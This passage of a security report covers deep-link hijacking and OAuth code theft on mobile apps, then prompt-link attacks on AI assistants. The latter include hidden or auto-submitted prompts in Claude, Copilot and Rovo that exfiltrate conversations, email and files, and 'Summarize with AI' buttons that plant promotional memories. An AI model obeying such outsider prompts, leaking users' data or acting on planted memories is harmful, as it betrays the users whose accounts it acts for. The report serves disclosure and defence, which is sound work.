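Amazon's music app was among the failures, because the file on `amazon.com` did not list it. The researchers did not distinguish honest mistakes from attempts to claim someone else's website, so the check may have been right to reject some of these apps. When they looked again in May, most of the problems remained, and some developers had introduced new ones while updating their files.

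iOS developers made mistakes too. Of 12,570 websites with Apple's file, about 15% served it without encryption or had formatting errors in it. But only 1,833 websites had Android's file. Liu and colleagues suggested that Apple's stricter rule explained the difference: an iOS developer who skipped verification lost the feature, while an Android developer lost very little.

They also found a flaw in how Android remembered a user's choice. If a user chose to always open an app's recipe links in that app, Android would also send it links to any other web address the app had claimed, such as a bank's, without asking again. Those links could contain session identifiers. The researchers confirmed the flaw on Android 6.0.1 and 7.1.1, using one author's blog as the target. iOS had a similar setting, but it covered only addresses the app had verified. The researchers reported the flaw to Google in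 February 2017 and were still waiting for a further response in June. They proposed remembering the choice separately for each website, or never opening unverified links in apps.

### Who was claiming other apps' links

Liu and colleagues also looked for apps that had claimed someone else's links. Many overlaps were harmless. For example, any app that opens files may claim the `file` scheme, and 369 apps shared a scheme for signing in with Twitter, many because their developers had copied it from an online tutorial. The researchers sorted the overlaps by hand and kept those where the scheme or web address appeared to belong to one app and the apps came from different developers.

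This left 893 apps that overlapped on custom schemes and 1,593 that overlapped on web addresses. The researchers called these cases malicious hijacking, but the totals include victims as well as suspected hijackers, and some overlaps were accidents. For example, Citibank's app and six unrelated apps had all chosen the scheme `deeplink`.

Other cases looked deliberate. QatarTaxi claimed every link for its more popular competitor Careem and sent the user to its own home screen. Apps from 305 developers other than Google had claimed `google.com`.

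Some apps offered to redirect web links to other apps. One, URLLander, had claimed PayPal's address, so it could receive the session identifier of a user who was logged in to PayPal. Another, AppRedirect, wrote every link it received, including all the parameters, to a log file. Both apps had more than 10,000 installations each.

On the million home pages, Liu and colleagues found about 2.6 million web links open to this kind of hijacking, compared with 7,242 links that used custom schemes. Websites had been publishing ordinary web links for decades, and once an app claimed an address, any existing link to it could open the app. The researchers concluded that Android's new links had made hijacking worse. But their evidence is mostly about unverified claims, which Android allowed in order to support older devices and links. The few apps that passed verification got the intended protection.

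Later research found weaknesses in the verified links themselves. *All Your App Links Are Belong to Us* (Tang, Sui and colleagues, 2020) examined attacks on them through instant apps, which run on Android without a full installation.

Android also has a type of link that can name the app that should open it, which prevents another app from intercepting the link by claiming the same scheme. Liu and colleagues found 1,203 of these links, on only 452 of the million home pages. Of those links, 25 didn't name an app and so lacked this protection.

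### Stolen sign-in codes and PKCE

Sign-in links are an attractive target because they can give access to a whole account. Many apps let people sign in with an account from another company through a standard called OAuth. The app opens that company's sign-in page in a browser, so the app never receives the password. After the user approves, the sign-in service redirects the browser to a link that returns the user to the app.

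In the safer version of OAuth, that link contains a temporary code, which the app exchanges for a token by contacting the service directly. If the link uses a custom scheme, a malicious app that has claimed the scheme can receive the code and exchange it first. *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) reported that attackers had already done this. Giving the app its own password would not prevent this attack, because every copy would contain the same password and an attacker could extract it from any of them.

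Their solution, PKCE (pronounced "pixy"), uses a new secret for every sign-in. The app generates a long random string called the verifier and calculates a second string from it, called the challenge:

`challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(verifier))`

SHA-256 is a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and the outer step only writes the result in characters that are safe in a link. Someone who sees the challenge therefore cannot work out the verifier. If the photo application used PKCE, a sign-in would go like this:

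1. The photo application generates a verifier, keeps it in memory and sends only the challenge to the sign-in service.
2. The user signs in. The service creates a code, records which challenge belongs to it and returns the code through the application's scheme.
3. The malicious flashlight app intercepts the link and presents the code to the service. The service asks for the verifier, which the flashlight app does not have. Any guess would produce a different challenge, so the service refuses.
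4. If the link reaches the photo application instead, it sends both the code and the verifier. The service calculates the challenge again, sees that it matches and returns a token.

The flashlight app can still disrupt the sign-in by keeping the code, but it cannot use the code to get into the account. The standard also allows a "plain" mode, in which the challenge is the same as the verifier. Plain mode stops an attacker who sees only the returning link, but not one who can also read the original request, such as in a system log. The standard requires apps to use SHA-256 if they can.

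PKCE would not have protected Wunderlist or Pinterest in the attacks by Xing and colleagues, because those links contained the token itself and there was no later exchange to protect. *OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps* (Denniss and Bradley, 2017), the IETF's guidance for installed apps, advises against the older method of putting the token in the link and requires PKCE. It also recommends returning the code through a verified link wherever possible.

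A developer who has to use a custom scheme is required to base its name on a domain they control, written in reverse, such as `com.example.app`. Another app can still claim that name, but the domain's owner would have a stronger case for asking the app store to remove the impostor than the owner of a generic name like `myapp` would.

Some apps do not follow the guidance. Iqbal's *OAuth Code Interception Through Intent Hijacking* demonstrates the theft on an Android app that did not use PKCE, where the stolen code gave full access to the test account. Doyensec's *Common OAuth Vulnerabilities* (2025) still warns developers about the problem.

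### An impostor that starts the sign-in itself

PKCE proves that the app collecting the token is the one that started the sign-in, but not that the app is genuine. Web-in-Security's *PKCE What Cannot Be Protected* (2017) pointed out that a malicious app can pose as another app from the start and generate its own verifier. PKCE's designers confirmed that their method does not cover this case.

Evan Connelly and Julien Ahrens later found that the weakness affected nearly 30 popular iOS apps. iOS lets an app open a sign-in page in a browser window that shares logins with Safari. When the sign-in finishes, iOS returns the link to the app that opened the window, even if another app has registered the link's scheme, so it makes no difference which app was installed first.

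For the attack to work, the victim had to install the malicious app, accept an iOS prompt, and already be logged in to the targeted service in Safari. The service also had to approve repeat sign-ins without showing anything. The iOS prompt named only the first website the app opened, which could belong to the attacker and redirect to the real sign-in page. The attacker's app then received a valid code for the victim's account, and it had the matching verifier because it had supplied the challenge.

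Connelly and Ahrens recommended verified links, which an impostor app cannot receive, or a screen that asks the user to approve each sign-in. In 2017, Denniss and Bradley had already advised services not to approve a sign-in automatically unless they could be sure which app was requesting it. Connelly and Ahrens did not expect Apple's app review to catch impostor apps, because the attacker could hide the redirect during review.

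### TikTok: the right app opens the wrong page

Even when a link reaches the right app, the app can mishandle it. Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TikTok Android app could lead to one-click account hijacking* (2022) describes a flaw (CVE-2022-28799) that a verified link could trigger. The attack required the victim only to open the link.

TikTok had verified its address `m.tiktok.com`, so Android opened links to it in the app without asking the user. Some of these links could redirect to internal links, which the app uses to move between its own screens and which a web page cannot open directly. One internal link loaded a web page inside the app in a WebView, a built-in browser component.

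TikTok had connected that WebView to the app through a JavaScript bridge, which lets code on a web page call functions in the app. Microsoft counted more than 70 such functions. Some could read or change private information, and others could send requests to any address using the victim's login.

To keep strangers' pages from getting this access, the TikTok app checked each page's address with TikTok's server before loading it, and normally rejected unknown websites. But Microsoft found that a link with two additional parameters could bypass the check, which let an attacker load their own page and use the bridge.

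In Microsoft's demonstration, one click sent the attacker the victim's tokens for uploading videos and changed the text on the victim's profile. An attacker could also have published private videos or sent messages in the victim's name.

The flaw affected both versions of TikTok for Android, which together had more than 1.5 billion installations. Microsoft reported it in February 2022, and TikTok released a fix within a month. Malwarebytes' *TikTok vulnerability could have allowed hijackers to take over accounts* quotes the official entry for the flaw, which lists versions before 23.7.3 as affected. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

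TikTok told Microsoft that redirecting to internal links raised no additional concerns. Microsoft thought the redirects gave attackers more of the app to target, because a public link could reach screens that only the app was supposed to open.

Microsoft advised developers to avoid JavaScript bridges where possible. Otherwise, it recommended that the app load only websites on a short approved list and open all others in the default browser, which has no access to the bridge. Developers should check the site's full address against the list, because a partial match can let an attacker's site through. They also need to keep the list up to date, since an attacker could register a listed domain that has expired.

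## What changes when the receiving application is an AI agent

Developers of ordinary applications write each action in advance, so a link can only select one and supply its inputs. Even argument injection used options that developers had already built. An AI agent also has a fixed set of tools, but its language model can combine them in any order to carry out a request written in plain language, so nobody can list in advance everything a link to an agent might cause.

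### The same sentence in two programs

A traditional link can be very limited in what it does. In Raycast, a keyboard launcher for apps and commands, each link names one command that the user has already enabled. Raycast asks for confirmation before running it, unless the user has chosen to skip that step. A link can also pass some starting text to the command, but the command's developer has already decided what happens to it.

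Suppose a link opens a calendar app and passes it the sentence "Send Priya the notes from Tuesday's meeting." The app uses the sentence only as the title of a new event. If a stranger wrote the link, the user has to delete an unwanted event.

Now suppose the same sentence goes to an agent with access to the user's files and email, and the user submits it:

1. The model calls a search tool to look for notes from Tuesday.
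2. The search finds two documents, so the model opens both to see which one fits.
3. The model searches the user's email for Priya's address.
4. The model drafts a message with the notes attached, and the agent sends it if its permissions allow.

The link contained no file name or address, and the model found both. This is convenient if the user made the link as a shortcut, but if a stranger made it, the stranger has sent a private document off the computer without knowing its name or where it was stored.

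### The confused deputy

The agent could open notes that were off limits to the stranger. A program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the company's billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

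Ordinary link handlers can be confused deputies too. TikTok's app and Zoom's hidden server both carried out requests from strangers' web pages, but the harm was limited to what those programs could do. An agent's authority depends on what its user has allowed and connected, and can extend to most of what the user can do on the computer.

Part of that authority is the agent's standing permissions, the actions it may take without asking. Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes several permission modes for coding sessions in Claude Desktop. In Manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In Accept edits mode, it edits files freely but still asks before most commands. Auto mode replaces most questions with background safety checks. Bypass permissions mode removes nearly all questions, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments. The agent might therefore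 ask before acting on the sentence about Priya on one computer and carry it out without asking on another.

Other agents vary in the same way. Microsoft's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* tells developers not to assume that the user will see an approval prompt each time the agent uses a tool. Whether one appears depends on the session's permissions, the organization's policy and the user's earlier approvals.

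Connected accounts add to the agent's authority, and they add more together than separately. Claude Desktop can connect to services such as GitHub and Slack, open other apps, and control the screen. The request about Priya required an agent that could both read files and send email, since neither ability alone would let it email a file to someone.

An agent's memory can increase the risk from links in two ways. If the agent has saved facts about the user's colleagues and projects, the model can act on a vaguer request, so the link's author needs to know less about them. An outsider's instruction saved to memory could also affect later sessions, long after the user has forgotten the link. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code in VS Code* describes a menu where users can read, edit and delete what Claude Code has saved, but this only helps people who check it.

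The same gap in authority appears when one program commands an agent without using a link. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) showed that a browser extension with control of the Claude website could run code on the user's computer through Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to Claude Desktop from a phone. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Weizman's company, Forever Security, tested this on one computer and reported no real attacks. By the company's account, Anthropic accepted the report as valid, closed it as a duplicate of a problem it already knew about, and said it would retire Dispatch.

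### Why checking the text helps less

The developer of a traditional handler can often make a link safe by checking the format of its text. The `picview` handler expects a file name, so its developer can reject quotation marks. A calendar app can reject a date whose month is 13. These checks work because the developer knows what the program will do with every value that passes.

The sentence about Priya would pass any check of this kind because it is short and contains nothing that a command line could mistake for an option. Whether the request is safe depends on whether the user or a stranger wrote it and on what the notes contain. Neither can be determined from the text, and the operating system rarely identifies the sender.

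A filter that blocked suspicious words such as "send", "delete" and "install" would make the agent useless, because people routinely ask agents to do these things. An attacker could also evade the filter by rephrasing the request or writing it in another language. Electron's list of forbidden options had gaps even though Chromium has a limited number of options, and a list of forbidden requests would have to anticipate every possible wording.

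Checks remain useful for parts of a link with a narrow purpose. For example, Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor accepts links that name a plugin, a package of additions to the agent. Anthropic limits the name to 100 characters and allows only unaccented letters, digits and three punctuation marks. The extension also rejects links that give a local folder or an unencrypted web address as the plugin's source.

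Checking the prompt itself also helps. In Claude Desktop, a slash or exclamation mark at the start of a message can trigger a command, but the app treats a link's prompt as plain text. Claude Code's extension removes invisible characters from prompts. If it finds any when the user presses Enter, it puts the cleaned text back in the box and waits for the user to send it again. These measures keep a link from triggering the app's own commands and help the user see what the model will receive, but they cannot determine whether the user would want the request carried out.

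### What current agents accept

Companies offer these links mainly to save people time. Anthropic suggests putting them in monitoring alerts and in the instructions engineers follow during an outage, so that one click opens the right project with a question already written. GitHub suggests adding links that open its Copilot app to tickets and internal tools.

The links can do more than they used to. A user asked for prompt links in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the forum thread *New Deep Link to Trigger Agent Requests*, someone who appears to work for the company replied that only Cursor's own bug reports and similar features could use such links, mainly because an outsider could easily write a malicious one. Cursor's *Deeplinks* now explains how anyone can write a prompt link of up to 8,000 characters. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex app commands* listed no links for installing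 plugins from an online marketplace, but OpenAI had documented them by June.

Cursor also accepts install links, which start the process of adding an MCP server to an agent application. The database company Prisma includes one in its documentation. Clicking it opens Cursor and guides the user through the installation. These links deserve particular care because a local MCP server can run any code on the user's machine, as Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* warns.

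The table below is based on the companies' documentation from June to November 2026. SSH, which appears in one row, is a standard way to control another computer over a network.

| Application | Maker | What a link can contain | What the user must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal | Anthropic | A folder or code repository to open; a prompt | Press Enter to send the prompt |
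| Claude Code in VS Code | Anthropic | A prompt; an earlier session to resume; a plugin to install | Send the prompt; choose which projects the plugin applies to |
| Claude Desktop, Code tab | Anthropic | A folder; a prompt; an SSH connection | Confirm the folder or connection; send the prompt |
| Claude Desktop, Chat and Cowork tabs | Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* | A chat or project to open; a prompt; in Cowork, folders and files to attach | Confirm each folder; send the prompt |
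| Codex app | OpenAI | A conversation, folder or settings page to open; a prompt; a plugin to install | Not spelled out for prompts, which appear in the input box |
| Cursor | Cursor | A prompt; a reusable command; a rule, meaning a standing instruction for the agent; an MCP server | Review and confirm; follow the installation steps for an MCP server |
| VS Code, MCP links | Microsoft | The configuration of an MCP server, or its name in a gallery | Review the server's details page and choose to install |
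| GitHub Copilot app | GitHub | A repository, branch or proposed code change; a prompt; the session's mode; an automation or plugin | Confirm the new session, automation or plugin |

Nearly all of these companies describe a step that the user must take before the agent starts work, but software does not always match its documentation. Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* reported that Claude Desktop submitted prompts from links without the user's review.

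The last column also covers only the start of a session. Once the user sends a prompt, the agent's standing permissions apply. Recent versions of Claude Code's extension start in Auto mode by default, in which an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews most actions. Pressing Enter may therefore be the user's only decision between opening the link and seeing the finished work. In GitHub's Copilot app, the link can select the session's mode, including one called autopilot, although the user still has to confirm the new session.

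### When an agent exposes less than an ordinary handler

A carefully designed agent can still be safer to open from a link than a flawed traditional program. Follina's victims, for example, could not read the harmful text and refuse it.

Claude Code displays a link's prompt before the model receives it, with a warning below the input box that the text came from an external link. In Manual mode, the user must also approve each edit and command. An attacker who relied on the agent working as designed would then have to get past the user at least twice.

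The user also has a better chance of noticing the problem. Few people would have recognized a dangerous Chromium option, even if Teams had displayed the whole command line before it started, but many more would question a stranger's link containing a prompt to email their meeting notes to someone. This advantage shrinks as prompts get longer. Claude Desktop accepts about 14,000 characters from a link, far more than most people would read closely. Above 1,000 characters, Claude Code displays the length and an instruction to scroll through the full text, because a long prompt can push instructions off the screen.

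The `vnc` links that Remmina opens can include a password, but a Claude Desktop link that names another computer cannot include a password, key file, or command. The app shows the user the computer's name and asks before it saves or opens the connection.

These protections depend on ordinary software, which can have flaws such as the argument injection in Claude Code's handler. Developers can fix a flaw like that without changing what the agent does. They have fewer ways to fix the problem with free text, because people use agents to turn written requests into actions. Microsoft could drop `ms-officecmd` links and leave Word working as before, but developers couldn't stop an agent from acting on text without defeating its purpose.

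## Links that carry a prompt

A prompt link contains a request in plain language, and the application that opens the link puts the request in an AI agent's input box. Some applications wait for the user to send it, while others send it immediately. In tests published in 2026, security companies used prompt links to copy private conversations, emails and company documents out of several assistants. Microsoft found ordinary businesses using these links to promote themselves.

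### From the link to the model

Web assistants and installed agents both accept prompt links. A made-up link to a web assistant could look like this:

`https://assistant.example/new?prompt=Plan%20a%20weekend%20in%20Lisbon`

A click on it would set off these steps:

1. The browser opens the assistant's website. If the user is already logged in, the page opens in their account.
2. The page reads the `prompt` parameter, decodes it and puts "Plan a weekend in Lisbon" in the input box.
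3. The user presses Enter, or the page submits the text itself.
4. The assistant's software sends the text to the model as the user's message, together with anything it normally includes, such as facts saved from earlier conversations and descriptions of the available tools.

For an installed agent, only the first step differs. The operating system passes the link to the agent's URL handler, so the prompt reaches a program that may have access to local files.

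Pre-fill leaves the third step to the user, who can read the text, change it or close the window. Auto-submit sends the prompt before the user can do any of this, and the model may have started calling tools by the time the user sees the prompt in the conversation.

In both designs, the text normally reaches the model as a user message. When an outsider hides instructions in a file or a web page, the agent's software can at least label the material as external. A prompt link puts the outsider's text where the user's own instructions belong, so the text has no such label unless the application adds one.

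Published reports often blur the difference between links that pre-fill a prompt and links that run it automatically. *RovoBlast* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes links to Atlassian's assistant Rovo in both ways. Microsoft's study of promotional links does the same. Anyone judging such a flaw needs to know which happened, because the victim has a chance to refuse a prompt that is only pre-filled.

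### Why products offer prompt links

Prompt links save typing for users of coding agents and for website readers. According to Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketers, "AI buttons" on articles and recipes let readers summarize the page in an assistant, ask follow-up questions, or save the page in the assistant's memory.

Auto-submit has a precedent in web search. A link to a search engine's results page runs the query immediately, as users expect. Some assistants also work as search tools and accept questions the same way. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes one example, the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which takes a question in ordinary language from its link.

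This design is riskier in an assistant that can read the user's mail, because the question in the link can also be an instruction to do something with that mail.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) credits two other security companies with earlier work on these links, Tenable for ChatGPT and LayerX for Perplexity. The mechanism was therefore known before the 2026 findings, most of which concern what an assistant could do after receiving the prompt.

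### Claudy Day: a hidden prompt that the user sends

In March 2026, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reported three flaws in Anthropic's websites and its Claude assistant. Oasis Security, where Luz leads research, combined the flaws into one attack.

The main flaw was in the input box on claude.ai, where a link could insert text that the box did not display. The user saw an ordinary request and pressed Enter, which also sent the hidden instructions to the model.

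The attack also needed a way to get data out. Claude can run code in a sandbox that blocks most internet connections but allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic's customers can store files there, so the hidden instructions could make Claude upload a file to the attacker's account.

The third flaw made the link look trustworthy. A redirect on claude.com forwarded visitors to any address without checking it. Google's advertising system checked only the name of the website, so an attacker could buy a search ad that displayed claude.com and led to the malicious link. The attacker could also use Google's targeting tools to aim the ad at a particular industry, or even at specific email addresses.

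The attack worked in a standard claude.ai session with no MCP servers or connected services, as long as the user sent the prompt. Claude could then search the user's earlier conversations for sensitive information, write what it found to a file and upload the file. Luz argued that connected tools would let an attacker do much more, such as read files or send messages.

Conversation history and memory can be revealing by themselves. Columbia Journalism Review described an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from eighty ChatGPT users, which found that 28 percent of the entries included information classified as sensitive under European privacy law. People discuss business plans, illnesses and money with assistants, so an attacker could ask for a general profile of the victim or for conversations on one subject, such as a planned merger.

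Claudy Day still required the user to send the prompt, but that step was much less useful because users cannot judge text that the screen does not show.

Anthropic had fixed the flaw in the input box by the time Oasis Security published the attack. Anthropic was still working on the other two flaws when Oasis Security updated its write-up in May.

### PromptFiction: the same request without the Enter key

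In July, Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* described a version of the attack that did not need the user to send anything. The company named it PromptFiction.

Claude Desktop registers the `claude` scheme with the operating system when the user installs it. Like links to claude.ai, its links could carry a prompt. The website put the prompt in the input box for the user to send, while the desktop app sent it immediately.

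The prompt then appeared in the conversation, where an attentive user might have noticed it. But Claude Desktop collapsed long messages to their first few lines, so an attacker could start with harmless text and hide the rest. Hiding the prompt this way did not require the flaw in the claude.ai input box, which Anthropic had already fixed.

What an attacker could gain depended on the victim's setup. Anthropic's Filesystem Server, listed in the table, is an MCP server that lets Claude read and write files on the user's computer.

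| Setup | Effect that Oasis Security reported | What the user had to do after the click |
|---|---|---|
| Standard installation | Claude copied earlier conversations to the attacker's account | Nothing |
| Filesystem Server installed | Claude could read and change local files | Approve each change, in some configurations |
| Filesystem Server installed, on the computer of someone who uses Claude to write programs | The attacker's code ran on the computer | Ask Claude for a program in the same session, approve the new file if asked, and run the program |

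The first row shows the strongest result because it needed no extra software and no action after the click. Oasis Security described the click as the whole interaction, but a browser may show a confirmation dialog before it opens another program.

The last row deserves more caution. The click only planted an instruction for later, although Oasis Security wrote that a single click had "become code execution." The attack also relied on the user asking for a program and running it. The published example shows the unwanted code inside the finished program, with a dummy address in place of the attacker's, but it does not show an attacker taking over a computer. Oasis Security considered the setup plausible because the Filesystem Server is one of the most popular MCP servers, but did not estimate how many Claude Desktop users had installed it.

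That example also shows a weakness in asking for permission. The user had requested a new file, so Claude's request to create one would have seemed routine, and the user could easily have approved it without reading the code.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2321 of Claude Desktop. A prompt from a `claude` link now waits in the input box until the user sends it, as it does on the website. Oasis Security acknowledged that its report was a duplicate, because another researcher had independently reported the same behavior to Anthropic. It published with Anthropic's permission, understanding that the other researcher did not plan to. Its report describes no attacks on real users.

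The fix is simple because the fault was in ordinary software. As Oasis Security pointed out, Claude followed the prompt it received. The app had already failed by accepting that prompt without any sign that a person had written it or agreed to send it. In 2019, Zoom's hidden web server similarly removed Safari's question about whether to open a meeting. Both companies fixed the problem by letting users decide again whether to proceed.

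The other parts of the attack needed separate fixes. Anthropic had dealt with the redirect behind the misleading ads by July. Oasis Security mentioned no fix for the route through Anthropic's file storage and said this route worked on a standard installation.

### Web links to Microsoft Copilot

Claude Desktop received its prompt from the operating system. A link to a web assistant opens an ordinary page in the browser, so it uses no custom scheme that another program could claim and starts no installed handler. Once the prompt reaches the input box, though, it follows the same path as in Claude Desktop.

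Because of this difference, administrators cannot block these links by deleting a registration, as they could with `ms-msdt`. The browser also shows no confirmation dialog for opening another application, because the user never leaves the browser. Filters that check a link's domain are little help when the link leads to the assistant's real website. The Next Web noted that such a filter would pass a link to microsoft.com.

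Varonis found three flaws of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. One of them, Reprompt, published in January 2026, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. When someone clicked a link containing a prompt, Copilot ran the prompt in that person's account as soon as the page loaded. The attack did not require plugins or connected services, and the victim did not have to type anything.

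In Varonis' test, Copilot sent the researchers the user's name, location and details of events from earlier chats, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). The transfer continued after the user closed the chat. Copilot's protections against sending personal data to outside websites did not stop the attack.

The link also contained only the attacker's first prompt. Copilot received further instructions from the researchers' server, which could choose each request based on the previous answer. Inspecting the link later would not reveal everything Copilot had disclosed. This limits what a company can learn by scanning prompt links, even if it saves every one.

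Microsoft told SecurityWeek that it had introduced protections against the Reprompt attack and was working on more (*New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*). The attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) examined Copilot Personal again in August. An ordinary prompt link now only filled the input box, but if the link also included an undocumented option, Copilot submitted the prompt when the page loaded. The researchers learned about the option by asking Copilot a series of questions about why its links could not submit prompts automatically.

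Varonis did not explain why prompts in ordinary links were submitted automatically in one report but not in the other. It told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, before the fix for Reprompt was complete, so CoSnitch did not simply replace Reprompt. Copilot's answers mentioned other options that Microsoft had already disabled, which suggests that Microsoft had been restricting automatic submission for some time but had missed one way to trigger it.

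If the user had not connected any apps, an attacker could get only what the user had shared with Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. If the user had linked Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, Copilot could search those too. In one test, it retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis reported that the prompt kept running even if the user closed the tab right after the page loaded.

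Varonis stressed that neither Gmail nor the sign-in system had failed. The user had allowed Copilot to read the mail, and the link's author used that permission, making Copilot a confused deputy. Copilot could also open web pages to summarize them, and this ordinary feature provided a way to send the data out.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. It stated in the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* that it had fully dealt with the problem on its own servers and that users had nothing to install. As with PromptFiction, more than one person noticed the flaw, and the advisory credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft. The advisory does not describe the fix, so it is unclear whether Microsoft removed the option or restricted what a submitted prompt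 could do.

### The same pattern in workplace assistants

Business assistants often have access to more data. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) used a prompt link to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which could reach the victim's email, calendar and company files. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* reports that RovoBlast used a prompt link to make Atlassian's Rovo disclose Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content containing personal data.

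The known dates and patch status of Varonis' four findings are as follows:

| Flaw | Assistant | Reported to the vendor | Fixed | Attacks on real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | None reported |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Not stated | By June 2026, on Microsoft's servers | None, according to Microsoft |
| RovoBlast | Atlassian Rovo | Not stated | Before August 7, 2026, according to Varonis | None reported |
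| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | August 18, 2026, on Microsoft's servers | None, according to Microsoft |

Atlassian's statement is less definite than the table. The company told SecurityWeek that it was helping customers add protective controls and was still investing in other solutions. It compared the attack to phishing and added that someone with access to the customer's system first had to give Rovo untrusted content. This is true in that an employee had to click the link, but the employee would not necessarily have known that clicking it gave Rovo anything. In *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, Mascellino (2026) reported that Rovo showed no warning and did not mark the session as started by outside text.

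Microsoft listed both CoSnitch and SearchLeak under command injection, a standard category for programs that fail to neutralize special characters in a command. The category fits because an outsider's text became an instruction, but it doesn't help much in fixing the flaws, since a request to search someone's mail needs no special characters.

Each of these attacks also needed an assistant that already had access to private data and a way to communicate with the outside world. Varonis cited the software developer Simon Willison, who warns against combining these two things with exposure to untrusted content in one agent. A prompt link supplies that content. Rovo's built-in research tool could visit websites by itself, so one agent could both collect the company's data and send it out.

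Varonis added that attackers can get data out even when the assistant has no direct internet connection. The assistant in SearchLeak had none, and the data left through another Microsoft service that the page trusted. Blocking one such route protects against the attack that used it, but attackers may be able to use another trusted service instead. Removing auto-submit is a more general defense because it affects every prompt that arrives by link, regardless of what the prompt would do.

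### "Summarize with AI" buttons

The attacks described so far were all demonstrations by researchers. In February 2026, Microsoft published evidence of prompt links in everyday use by marketers.

Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, law and software. Each prompt was meant to make an assistant remember something favorable about the company behind it. The links pointed to assistants including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

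Many of the links were behind website buttons labeled "Summarize with AI," and some arrived by email. A typical prompt told the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts included entire passages of advertising, with lists of product features. Microsoft called the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

Every case involved a real business, and one of them was a security company. They did not need much technical skill. Microsoft traced the trend to free code and website plugins that create the buttons, marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs." (SEO, or search engine optimization, is the business of getting websites to rank higher in search results.)

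Marketers and security researchers describe these buttons very differently. Search Engine Land presented saving a site to an assistant's memory as a convenience for the reader, and noted that the buttons do not change Google's rankings, retrain any model or guarantee that an assistant will cite the site. Microsoft compared them to adware, because the promotion stays with the user and appears without clear consent. The label largely determines whether the reader has agreed to this, because someone who clicks "Summarize" rather than "Remember this site" has not asked for the second half of the prompt, which tells the assistant to remember the site.

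The email sample cannot show how common the practice is across the web. Microsoft did not publish how many links it examined, so the 50 prompts cannot be converted to a percentage. It also did not explain exactly how it identified the prompts. It advises companies to search for words such as "remember" and "trusted source" in links to assistants. If it used a similar search, it would have missed prompts that made the same request in other words.

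### How a saved memory outlasts the click

Suppose someone clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on the blog of a company that sells accounting software. Their assistant opens with the company's prompt already filled in, and either the user sends it or the page submits it automatically. The model writes the summary, but it also calls the assistant's memory tool and saves a note that this company is a reliable source on accounting.

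The user reads the summary and closes the page. Three weeks later, they open a new conversation and ask which accounting program would suit a small shop. The assistant's software adds saved notes, including the company's, to the text it sends the model, because notes about the user's business and preferences normally improve the answer. The user didn't open this conversation through the link, so they have little reason to connect the recommendation with a button they clicked weeks before.

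An attacker can steal a conversation only if the assistant acts during the session that the link started, whereas planting a saved note takes one successful write, after which the link is no longer needed.

CoSnitch tested how long such a note could last. The researchers planted it through a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarize, although Varonis wrote that a prompt link could also write to memory. The note belonged to the account, so it remained until the user deleted it, even after they changed the password, logged out of every session or set up the device again. Someone who took these usual steps after a break-in could reasonably believe that the problem was over. In one example, the planted note led Copilot to describe a known security flaw as harmless.

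A false note in memory matters more when the assistant can act on it as well as give advice. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, gives the example of a web page that gets an agent to save a false preference for skipping the second step of identity checks. The agent then skips that step in every later session.

Users can usually find and delete saved notes in the assistant's settings. Microsoft recommends doing so regularly, but acknowledges that people may not suspect a problem, or may not know where to look if they do.

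### Whether the promotional prompts worked

Microsoft's figures count attempts. It did not publish the data needed to measure success: how many people clicked the links, how many of the prompts reached a model, how often the assistant saved the note, and whether later answers changed. In Microsoft's demonstration, an unnamed assistant saved an invented website as a trusted source, so the method worked at least once. Its examples of harm, such as a business that fails after following biased investment advice, are hypothetical.

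Microsoft also reported that results varied between assistants and over time. It had added protections to Copilot, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behavior.

One experiment suggests that a promotional instruction can backfire with some models. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) placed such instructions in the material that models received when they recommended brands. The share of answers recommending the promoted brand rose by 23 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT models, but fell by 18 points in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and by 46 in Claude Opus.

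The experiment placed its instructions among retrieved documents, where a model trained to resist prompt injection has some reason to be suspicious. It did not test prompt links, which deliver an instruction as the user's own message, or saved notes, which can look like a preference the user once expressed. Claude might treat instructions from these sources more favorably.

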